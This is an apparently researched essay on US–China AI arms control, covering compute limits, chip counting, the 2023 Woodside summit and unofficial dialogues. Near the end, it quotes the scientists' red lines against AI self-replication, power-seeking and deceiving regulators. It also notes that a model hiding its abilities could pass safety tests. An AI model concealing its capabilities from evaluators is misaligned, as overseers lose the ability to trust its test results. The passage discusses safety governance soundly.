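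In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. He thinks this is a defensible place to start because a large run is a visible industrial event that needs chips, power and coordination. But better software makes such a limit less effective over time, as Lamberth and Scharre had warned. Models can also gain new abilities by using more computation on each answer, without a new training run. Both governments could therefore comply with the limit and still get the result they had meant to prevent.

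Gan describes another way an agreement could weaken over time. In Gan's example, both countries pause frontier development but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. After two years of pause, a country that secretly resumes work has four times its original research capacity and the same amount of research to complete. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74. The other side then has less time to notice and respond, so both must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the response time drops below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

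In the model, waiting for parity also has a drawback. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China might be more willing to negotiate as an equal, but the resulting agreement would be harder to keep. Gan's payoffs are assumptions, and different ones would change the dates, but the mechanism is plausible wherever chips accumulate during a pause.

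Some rules go out of date more slowly because they contain no numerical limit that technical progress could make obsolete, such as a promise that humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Broad wording may help too. The political scientist Justin Canfil argues that removing ambiguity from international law, which lawyers have long thought essential to compliance, can make the law harder to apply to new technologies. A new method can get around a precise rule, as gas canisters did with the Hague ban on gas projectiles. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil 2026) also finds that international law can be remarkably resilient to change.

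Numerical limits need frequent revision, which works best if the two sides have already done technical work together. The scientists who developed the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty spent two decades on it. Daley thinks that joint work on AI would have to run in short cycles and could begin unofficially. This makes Kissinger and Allison's advisory group more valuable than it seems in comparison with the summit. Even before the two governments have agreed on anything, a standing group could learn what each side can measure and notice when a limit has stopped working.

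### Counting chips

Kissinger and Allison name computing capacity as one reason why only two countries could train the best models, and they want an American commission to require continuous assessment of it. They do not connect this with their worry about verification, although computing capacity can be counted even if AI itself cannot. If scarce computing power creates the window, governments could also limit computing power, as Lamberth and Scharre had argued that spring.

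Later proposals make that connection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would gather nearly all AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing or that they were powered off. According to the paper, this is currently the only feasible option short of destroying the existing chips, because they have few built-in security features.

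In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at declared sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect existing methods to be technically sufficient for the first two, because inspectors can shut down a declared site and only a handful of companies make the essential parts and machines for producing chips. One company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

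Hidden chips are the weak point. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. It has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably spot facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. As developers need fewer chips to build a dangerous model, more of the sites that matter will be too small to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that would weigh heavily in any negotiation.

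The nuclear record suggests that disputes over inspections can weigh heavily on arms control. In early 1963, Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete test ban, and Washington wanted seven. They never resolved this and other differences, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Checking AI raises a similar difficulty, because inspectors who confirm that a training run stayed under its limit might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Daley expects a cycle in which fear of spying makes governments restrict access, and the remaining uncertainty gives opponents at home a reason to demand more. In 2019 Kissinger thought secrecy would make AI arms control nearly impossible. Counting chips requires much less disclosure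 than he had in mind then, but it does not remove his objection.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July 2026 by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that AI arms control cannot work. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. They conclude that neither computing time nor model weights lend themselves to inspections or ceilings. They note that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this case, from a conversation with one of them. They want Washington to deny China and its partners the chips, tools, software and cloud access that AI requires.

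Dodge and Hochberg are right that counting cannot control how people use a model. But their argument about chips is inconsistent, because officials who want to withhold chips must also know where the chips go. They report that present controls leak, citing at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can fix the leaks well enough to deny chips to China, they can probably count chips well enough for a rough limit. The real disagreement is over trust. Denying China chips does not require Beijing's consent, and Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to cheat on anything it signs. This political objection would hold even if the counting worked perfectly.

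So it looks possible to verify a limit on large training runs for some years, but mostly not a limit on how armies use their models. For military uses, Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* considers norms more likely than arms control, which has historically depended on visible tests, quantities or use.

### Asking for help while withholding chips

The essay never mentions the American controls on chip exports to China, which were a year old when it appeared. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), a commentary in The Strategist, on the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, made them the main objection in the week that Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. It considered it unlikely that Washington could get Beijing to help build a non-proliferation system while enforcing a counter-proliferation system aimed at China. It suggested starting instead with the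 Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate controls on the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons and could add AI models to their list. But it conceded that containing AI's dangers worldwide would need China's collaboration.

Allison answered in 2024 that history had already shown such cooperation to be possible. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the deadliest adversaries the world had seen, Allison wrote, yet they worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. This example counters the claim that rivals cannot cooperate at all, but it does not fully address the Australian objection. By the 1960s Moscow had its own nuclear arsenal and was helping to keep other countries from acquiring one, whereas China is one of the countries that the chip controls restrict.

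Beijing can resent the controls and still want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Chinese tests of open models suggest that it does, and Beijing can run them without any favour from Washington. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that states with very different world views have acted together on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation when they thought it was in their interest.

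The two governments have also kept talking with controls in force. Their leaders agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Australian commentary had doubted only a joint system of non-proliferation, which would go much further than a dialogue. The Chinese expert Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, agrees that the two countries have a special responsibility for military AI but thinks strategic rivalry hinders genuine cooperation.

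### How far the nuclear analogy goes

In January 2024 the Finnish Institute of International Affairs published *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara 2024), a more even-handed assessment of the nuclear analogy that does not discuss the essay itself. McNamara finds some value in the analogy because the nuclear arms race is a warning about unmanaged competition, the stigma against new nuclear powers shows that a norm can last, and the scientists who helped design nuclear safeguards have counterparts in AI today.

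McNamara also sees limits to the nuclear precedent. Much of AI is easier to copy than nuclear weapons once someone has done the expensive early work, so stigma alone would come under serious pressure. AI is also used throughout society, not just by the military, which makes it hard to agree on which dangers to address first. AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists did. Even the Nonproliferation Treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force.

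Kissinger and Allison could answer most of this. A model can be copied only after it is trained, and they wanted restraint while only two countries could train the best models. McNamara himself notes that governments can track chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium. The breadth of AI matters less to a proposal that covers only catastrophic uses, and McNamara also suggests beginning with narrow military questions such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing, though he doubts that even this is likely soon. The 25 years was the time it took to build a worldwide system, whereas the two superpowers negotiated limits on their own missiles in two and a half years.

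McNamara's most distinctive suggestion, which conflicts with the essay, is to use a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. Under this idea, one power voluntarily shows restraint and keeps pressing the others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to try this because it cares less about military advantage and would gain from a slower race. But the European Union is behind, so it would give up little by holding back, and Washington and Beijing would have little reason to copy it. A gesture from the leader would be more persuasive, though Kissinger and Allison thought no leader would make one that involved giving up the technology.

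### Allison's restatement in 2024

Allison returned to the subject in 2024, after a week of discussion at the Aspen Strategy Group, a forum of former officials and business leaders. The resulting paper, *The National Insecurity of AI*, refers readers to the 2023 essay but is more cautious in tone. He and Kissinger had called the danger so compelling that leaders must act now, but in the new paper he wrote that no one knows how likely the extreme risks are or what to do about them. They had also called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons at least as significant as the similarities, and Allison now called the differences more salient.

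The paper explains more clearly than the essay why rivals cooperate. Allison writes that each superpower would have preferred to be the only one with the bomb, then to be one of two, then one of several, so both had reason to stop its spread. Each also wanted the other government to keep firm control of its weapons. The United States had put electronic locks on its weapons so that only the president could authorise their use, and it had an interest in the Soviet Union doing the same.

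This reasoning works only once a country has given up on winning outright, because a government that thinks it can win has little reason to settle for being one of two. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 ended Washington's hope of keeping a nuclear monopoly. Nothing comparable has happened in AI, and in the same paper Allison reports that American security experts are virtually unanimous that the United States must stay ahead, while Xi wants the same for China. Russia Matters reported that at Harvard in November 2024 Allison heard Schmidt argue that even a lead of a few months might grow, and warned that one side's fear of falling behind for good could cause a pre-emptive conflict.

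The paper also raises a difficulty for the summit that Allison and Kissinger had proposed. He calls nationalising the leading AI companies "sheer fantasy". Short of a catastrophe, he expects Washington to limit AI no more successfully over the coming decade than it limited social media companies over the last. A president who cannot restrain American companies has little to offer Xi in return for restraining Chinese ones. This may be why the 2024 paper argues for exploring arms control without repeating the proposals for a summit, a commission or an agency.

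At the Harvard event that November, Allison and Schmidt made more concrete proposals. They called for international agreements to ban weapons that make their own decisions, which they described as the most obvious restriction, and for strict human control of AI systems that can improve themselves. In 2023 Allison and Kissinger had not named any system they wanted to limit.

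## The Woodside agreement of November 2023

Kissinger and Allison had asked Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI arms control around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. The two presidents met on 15 November 2023, 33 days after the essay appeared, at the Filoli estate in nearby Woodside. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, but announced no agenda or date, and no limit on what either country could build or use.

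### What the presidents agreed

At his press conference that afternoon, Biden listed AI last among three results, after cooperation against fentanyl and the return of direct military contacts. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), he promises to "get our experts together" to discuss risk and safety, and says that every major leader wants to talk about AI. He spent only a few sentences on the subject, and no reporter asked about it. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is two sentences long, and the second gives the location of the estate.

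The other results were more specific. The two governments named the military channels they would reopen, including regular talks on safety at sea and calls between theatre commanders, and set up a working group on illegal drugs. Biden and Xi also agreed that either could telephone the other directly and get an answer, which was closer to the hotline of 1963 than anything they agreed on AI. Xi had refused to consider such a call in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, according to the research institute Pacific Forum.

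The White House published its readout, or summary, of the meeting as *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023).

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks on AI | The leaders "affirmed the need" to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks | The presidents agreed to promote dialogue and cooperation in various areas, including government talks on AI |
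| Place of AI in the text | One sentence of its own | In lists with climate change, counternarcotics, law enforcement, and science and technology |
| Arms control | In a separate list of working-level consultations, which omits AI | No mention |
| Technology controls | Washington will keep advanced US technology from undermining its security | The controls hold back China's development, and Washington should lift its sanctions |

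The Chinese readout is clearer than the American one that the presidents agreed to hold talks, but it is less clear about their purpose and never connects AI with danger. In it, Xi raises AI under "mutually beneficial cooperation", the third of five "pillars" he proposed for the relationship, and Biden also offers to strengthen cooperation on AI.

Each government described the conversation it wanted to have. Biden had signed an executive order on 30 October that, according to Pacific Forum, required companies to notify the government when they trained models that posed security risks and to share their safety test results. On technology, Xi complained about the export controls, which Washington had tightened on 17 October, four days after the essay appeared.

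Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, later gave two further reasons to the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). He said Chinese officials found American worries about extreme risks from frontier models rather abstract and tended to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Beijing could therefore accept talks without accepting Washington's reasons for them. Sullivan was explaining his own policy and gave only the American side, but his account fits the wording of the two texts.

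Chinese officials did speak about AI risks in other settings, so the difference is easy to exaggerate. The day before the summit, the Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Pengyu, told Semafor that China wanted to work with all parties to cope with the risks of military AI (*U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*, 2023).

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the result modest. In Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, he warned that Washington did not yet know which Chinese agency it would deal with. The Cyberspace Administration wrote China's domestic AI rules, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to the British AI summit two weeks earlier. Sheehan advised the two sides to exchange practices first and leave binding agreements for later, because national rules would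 probably affect how companies built their models more than any treaty would. His proposal is less ambitious than arms control but resembles the private conversation that Kissinger and Allison wanted the presidents to have.

American critics objected that the Chinese government could not be trusted, The Washington Times (2023) reported the next day. That objection is serious for a treaty but much weaker for an agreement to talk, which gave Beijing no commitments to break. A better objection was that China might use the talks for another purpose. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, had heard before the summit that Beijing wanted an AI working group so that it could "complain about tech controls", according to Semafor. The Chinese delegation did much the same in Geneva six months later.

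### The weapons pledge that did not come

For four days before the summit, a much larger result seemed possible. On 11 November the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported, citing two sources, that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads (Patrick, Magnier and Wang, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*). Such a pledge would have gone further than anything Kissinger and Allison proposed for the first meeting, and it would have been arms control in the strict sense if it had bound both countries.

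Observers doubted that the two countries would make a firm commitment on AI. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, Bishop (2023) wrote that he would be "shocked if they go so far as a pledge" and expected a working group. Semafor's sources also correctly predicted a channel for talks. Matt Murray, the US official responsible for the Asia-Pacific forum, said he did not expect an "agreement" on AI. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) found no sign that either country would accept a binding restriction, and added that American law arguably stops a president from agreeing to one without Congress.

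The drone half of the reported pledge was less plausible than the other. Both countries already had autonomous drones, and Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution doubted that they would give them up just because AI was doing the flying. China's definition of autonomous weapons was also a problem. It tends to include only weapons that humans can neither oversee nor switch off once they are running, so Beijing could support a ban that left out nearly every system an army might want. Without months of argument over definitions, a shared promise on drones would have meant very little.

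The nuclear half looked easier. Joe Wang, a former official at the State Department and the National Security Council, told Breaking Defense that even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. But the State Department had already dropped a promise of human control over nuclear weapons from the norms Bonnie Jenkins had presented in February. Jenkins explained on 13 November, two days before the summit, that the promise had risked becoming a stumbling block for other states. Without it, 45 countries had joined the United States in endorsing the norms, but China had not. China was also among the eight countries that abstained when 164 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

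Neither president announced a pledge. The South China Morning Post's summit-day report, *Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, in first meeting in a year*, still listed agreements on autonomous weapons and nuclear warheads among the expected results, but the readouts include neither. Some later accounts also went beyond the readouts, which do not mention weapons or an emergency line in connection with AI. Pacific Forum describes an agreed working group to keep unsupervised AI out of the command of critical weapons, especially nuclear ones. Asia Times wrote that the presidents had affirmed the need for talks about AI in sensitive military functions, though it did not expect a joint declaration. The Los Angeles Times recalled a planned "red phone" for AI emergencies. These accounts may reflect what officials were hoping for.

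Sullivan's later statements confirm that the nuclear pledge came a year after the Woodside summit. In Lima in November 2024 he told reporters that the two countries were affirming human control over nuclear decisions for the first time (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he adds that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Work on it must therefore have begun by the time of the summit, so the newspaper's sources may have been describing a real American request that Beijing had not yet accepted. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund supports this reading, having said before the summit that the White House wanted to engage China on the role of AI in nuclear command. There is no similar support for the newspaper's claim about autonomous weapons.

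### The case that the essay had an effect

Kissinger and Allison published a call for talks in October 2023, and Biden and Xi agreed to something similar in November. Breaking Defense noted that AI was a new item on the US–China agenda, which makes the timing more striking.

Kissinger had also met Xi in Beijing that July. Before he returned, the South China Morning Post's *Henry Kissinger’s ‘heart-to-heart’ talks with Xi Jinping in China* quoted a source as saying that both sides expected him to convey his view of Chinese thinking to Washington. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, he and Allison write that discussions with "key scientists in both governments" had convinced them that talks could be highly productive. Biden's adviser Anne Neuberger had also heard his Cathedral proposal in 2022. His ideas could therefore have reached officials long before the essay did, and a study of his influence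 that began on 13 October 2023 would miss most of it.

But access shows only that he had the opportunity, not that he raised AI with Xi or that Xi took his advice. His access also makes the timing harder to interpret, because people who talk to both governments know what those governments are ready to do. If they recommend it in public a month beforehand, they will look influential whether or not they were.

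The summit also matched the request less closely than the dates suggest. Kissinger and Allison wanted the leaders to discuss AI at length, face to face. The presidents and their advisers met for a little over four hours (Chalfant, 2023, *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*) and also had to cover Taiwan, fentanyl, Ukraine, Gaza and trade. Neither readout shows whether they compared their views of the risks in private, as Kissinger and Allison had asked.

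The presidents agreed to talks between governments, known as Track I, but did not create the advisory group of scientists. The closest they came was Biden's remark about getting experts together.

The agreement did not adopt the essay's most distinctive claim, that AI belonged in the tradition of arms control. The American readout lists arms control, but not AI, among the subjects for continuing consultations. The two governments already had a suitable channel. On 7 November Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, had met Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, to discuss nuclear weapons, and the idea of notifying each other of missile launches came up. The presidents did not add AI to that channel. They did adopt the general idea that Washington and Beijing should talk about AI, which Anja Manuel, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman had all urged earlier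 in 2023.

### Other reasons for the talks

Diplomacy already under way largely explains the form of the agreement. In Bali in November 2022, Biden and Xi had begun to build what American officials called guardrails, regular contacts meant to keep competition from turning into conflict. The balloon incident interrupted this work, and officials spent the spring and summer of 2023 reviving it.

Pacific Forum dates visible preparations for a presidential meeting to early September, more than a month before the essay. Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Malta on 16 and 17 September. In late October and early November, American and Chinese officials met on economic policy, finance, North Korea, maritime issues and arms control. Semafor noted before the summit that an AI channel would follow this pattern. The US government was already setting up working groups on nearly every subject,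 so it did not need much persuading to add one on AI.

Events that autumn, rather than the guardrails, explain why AI was one of the subjects. Biden's order of 30 October had made AI one of his signature domestic issues. In October Xi used the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting on China's overseas investment programme, to announce a Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Cyberspace Administration had taken the lead in writing. The essay appeared the same month, but his officials must have drafted most of the initiative before then. On 1 and 2 November, before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, American and Chinese delegations discussed the dangers of AI at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which the essay had mentioned as a coming event.

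Unofficial contacts began even earlier. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), by Ryan Hass, a former US official, and R. David Edelman, draws on seven years of a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which must have begun around 2019. When Semafor asked Liu about possible AI announcements, he pointed to discussions between Chinese and American think tanks. These dialogues are at least as likely to have prepared the agreement as an essay published a month before it.

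American officials had also wanted such talks before. Sheehan told Semafor he had heard that Washington approached China about military AI at various times and "had gotten burned", because American diplomats thought the Chinese were not engaging seriously. An author interviewed by The Wire China recalled that friends in the Biden administration who had worked on the chip controls said they would gladly have discussed something like arms control for AI, but doubted that China was interested. This account is second-hand, but it fits what Sheehan had heard.

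If Washington was already willing to hold talks, Beijing's decision to agree in November 2023 needs more explanation. The Washington Times (2024) described the talks as something Biden had sought from Xi. Kissinger's standing was unusually high in Beijing, so his influence is more plausible there than in the White House. But Xi also wanted calmer relations while China's economic recovery was disappointing, and AI talks gave his officials another place to object to the chip controls. He gave up very little by agreeing, since he had accepted no limits.

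### What the participants have said

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang Yi were convinced "at a conceptual level" that AI required some cooperation, and that they authorised the talks. He added that they felt much less urgency than the Americans and saw the matter as a long process. He did not mention Kissinger or the essay to the newspaper or in his own 2026 article.

Xi's remark about urgency is evidence against the idea that Kissinger had persuaded him. Kissinger's timing argument was for acting quickly, and a leader who accepted it would hardly have treated AI talks as a long-term process. Xi may still have valued Kissinger's advice more generally, as a reason to agree to an American request that he did not find pressing.

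Sullivan came close to the essay's reasoning. In his article he writes that engagement cannot wait because the technology moves so fast and diplomatic breakthroughs are so hard to reach. He sees "some merit" in the comparison with nuclear arms control, which he credits to "many commentators", but gives five reasons why AI needs more innovative methods. By 2026 many people were making the same case, so he may have reached it without the essay.

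On 14 November, Allison published *Avoiding World War III* (Allison 2023), an article on what the meeting was "really about". According to the summary on the website Russia Matters, it was about the rivalry between a rising China and an established United States, and how to keep that rivalry from ending in an unintended war. The summary does not mention AI, although Allison had more reason than most to connect the summit with it. This suggests that he did not think his AI proposal was about to become policy, but the evidence is weak, since he had been writing about the rivalry for years.

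The White House had not given AI much prominence either. On 9 November, almost four weeks after the essay, officials previewed the summit for reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023). Their prepared remarks named climate change and counternarcotics as areas for cooperation and did not mention AI. When a reporter asked whether the presidents would discuss fentanyl, AI and detained Americans, an official said it was "possible" that all three would come up. The officials may have been saving an announcement for the summit, or the two governments may have settled on AI late, in which case the essay could have had a small influence.

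Kissinger and Allison's essay appeared before the agreement, but the record does not show that it led to the agreement. No official on either side credited the essay in the statements described here, and the guardrails diplomacy, Biden's domestic agenda, the Chinese initiative and the Bletchley summit are enough to explain the agreement. The talks would probably have happened even if Kissinger and Allison had published nothing. Notes of Kissinger's July meeting with Xi, or White House planning papers from October 2023, could change that judgement.

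## Unofficial dialogues and proposed agendas, November 2023 to May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside that their governments would talk about AI, but left open what the talks should cover. Officials needed six months to arrange the first meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In the meantime, think tanks, scientists and companies proposed agendas. Most of these proposals fell far short of arms control, and few relied on the nuclear comparison that Kissinger and Allison had made.

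### How officials explained the talks

Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi arranged the launch of the AI talks during 12 hours of meetings in Bangkok in late January 2024. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan’s Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024), a US official told reporters that both sides had repeated their interest in discussing the safety and risks of advanced AI and expected to meet in the spring. The official said US technology controls would stay in place.

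Sullivan gave his reasons in public on 30 January, in a speech and discussion published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*. He said the new dialogue would help the two countries "manage risk". He also said his government wanted a few working-level consultations on carefully chosen subjects, like the one on fentanyl that had met in Beijing that day, and was not interested in "dialogue just for dialogue's sake". When an audience member asked about a European treaty on AI, Sullivan said that Washington and Beijing had very different visions of how to govern the technology, so their dialogue would concentrate on the responsibility of two major AI powers to manage its risks.

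In his speech, Sullivan argued that two countries competing as hard as the United States and China must keep the competition from turning into conflict. He did not compare AI with nuclear weapons or argue that talks had to begin before the technology matured. The closest he came to that comparison was to say that the United States had decades of experience in talking to its competitors and even working with them. He mentioned the Cold War as something to avoid.

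Shortly before the Geneva talks, another official gave the same reason, saying that "intense competition requires intense diplomacy" and that this was particularly true of AI (NY1, *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns*, 2024). The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 rested on similar reasoning. This reasoning would justify talks at any stage of a technology, so it gives the timing argument little support.

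Matt Sheehan came closer to that argument. Writing with Huang and colleagues the day after the Woodside summit, he argued that dialogue has the greatest effect while scientists and policymakers in both countries are still working out how to regulate AI. His version assumes only that rules are easier to influence before governments have written them, and does not rely on nuclear history.

### What the think tanks proposed

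In January 2024, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass proposed a full agenda in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They thought the two governments might talk past each other because "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars to a robot apocalypse. They also thought the dialogue would become another place to air grievances unless officials chose specific problems to discuss.

They suggested three subjects. On military uses, both countries should work toward common expectations of rigorous testing before fielding AI systems, and should agree early that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. On data, experts could write standards for sharing climate or disease records, with techniques that let a developer train a model without seeing the sensitive information. The third subject was labels for AI-generated material, which do little good if only one country adopts them.

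Webster and Hass also advised leaving out the chip controls, which China would want to discuss, and Chinese surveillance, which some Americans would want to condemn. They argued that neither government would give way on these subjects and that either one could take up all the time in the talks. In July 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) still advised both governments to leave export controls out of their talks.

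Hass returned to the subject that April with Colin Kahl in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They added dangers that both countries face, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, or AI help in releasing dangerous pathogens. They also asked which channel a government should use when a deepfake video made in the other country begins to spread in its own. They drew on the precedent of cybersecurity to argue that governments should set clear guidelines early.

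Three weeks after the Geneva talks, Christian Ruhl proposed a hotline based on a historical model in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). He reasoned that prevention will sometimes fail, so governments also need ways to respond to incidents and contain them.

Neither of the Brookings commentaries explains how one government would check on the other. The table gives what each proposal would probably involve.

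| Proposal | What each side would reveal | How the other could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only humans decide on a nuclear launch | A statement of policy | Barely, because the software sits inside secret command systems |
| Rigorous tests before armies use AI systems | Test procedures, and perhaps where systems fail | By comparing written standards, without seeing results |
| Compatible labels for AI-generated media | Labelling methods | By examining published images and video |
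| A channel for questions about deepfakes | What a government knows about who made them | By tracing the material independently |
| An incident hotline | That something has gone wrong, and roughly what | Only afterwards, if the damage spreads abroad |

The nuclear promise is easy to make, since neither side has to prove that it is complying. Sheehan recommended it as an opening gesture in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024): "It's not a huge sacrifice, but is meaningful symbolism." It might also have a small practical effect, because a president who makes the promise in public is instructing his own officers and engineers, who would otherwise be free to automate a little more each year.

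Shared methods for testing models are hard to arrange because they can reveal sensitive information. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, testers have to decide what dangerous help would look like, so explaining the test passes on some of that knowledge. The results also show a rival how good the model is. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief on what unofficial dialogues can safely discuss, names both problems. It calls the first "proliferation", meaning the spread of information about how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities, and the second the unintended disclosure of capabilities. The two countries could probably compare how they organise their tests, and who has to approve a model afterwards, long before they could compare the tests themselves.

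Neither Brookings commentary suggests joint rules for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. Although Kissinger and Allison's history contains a precedent, in that the superpowers regularly told each other how they guarded their arsenals, Washington and Moscow were worried about third parties. In AI, each government may most fear theft by the other, so describing its security measures to the other would be unwise.

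### Companies and scientists

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had held unofficial meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of the report, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions. An unnamed negotiator said that the organisers had first briefed White House, British and Chinese officials.

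The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that usually works in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. Participants discussed the technology's risks and encouraged investment in safety research, but no account mentions a signed text. They planned further meetings on technical proposals for aligning AI systems with each society's laws and culture, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). Most of these details come from one newspaper's anonymous sources, though the group's founder, Salman Shaikh, confirmed the meetings and their purpose on the record.

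ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, as Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reported. American developers were therefore talking to Chinese academics, and any understanding they reached would have left out the Chinese companies that build models.

The most ambitious of the unofficial meetings was the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, a Western non-profit project, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI. Twenty-four people signed the resulting statement, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and two people from Chinese companies, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang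 of ByteDance.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) said that coordination by scientists and governments had helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe "in the depths of the Cold War" and that humanity needed to coordinate again. It also called for tests for its red lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk that any system would cross one. The Cold War record supports the case for coordination better than the case for acting before a crisis, since the hotline and the test ban of 1963 both came after the Cuban missile crisis.

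They proposed five red lines:

- No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No system should act to increase its power unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

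An agreement based on these red lines would depend on detecting the last ability, deception, which may be the hardest of the five to test for. A developer would have to show that its model stays within the lines, for instance by testing it, but a model able to hide its abilities could pass the tests.

For enforcement, the signatories wanted each government to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability. An international audit would then decide whether a country's regulations met a common standard, and a country that failed would lose access to world markets. Governments would have to disclose less than they would under inspections, because the auditors would judge a country's rules and might never enter a laboratory. However, a country could adopt excellent rules and exempt its own armed forces from them.

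They also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that one signatory, the Beijing Academy's founding chairman Zhang Hongjiang, suggested a minimum of 10 or 15 percent at public events later that month. Signing imposed no obligations, and the newsletter noted that Zhipu and ByteDance had not accepted any concrete measures.

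On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is the organisers' own account, and it does not name the officials. It does show that the proposals reached people in the Chinese government two months before the Geneva talks.

Other dialogues involved people closer to defence and diplomacy. Experts with close government ties met in Thailand in the same week as the official talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the meeting as a deeper exchange. By then, participants in the long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had reached a common understanding that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

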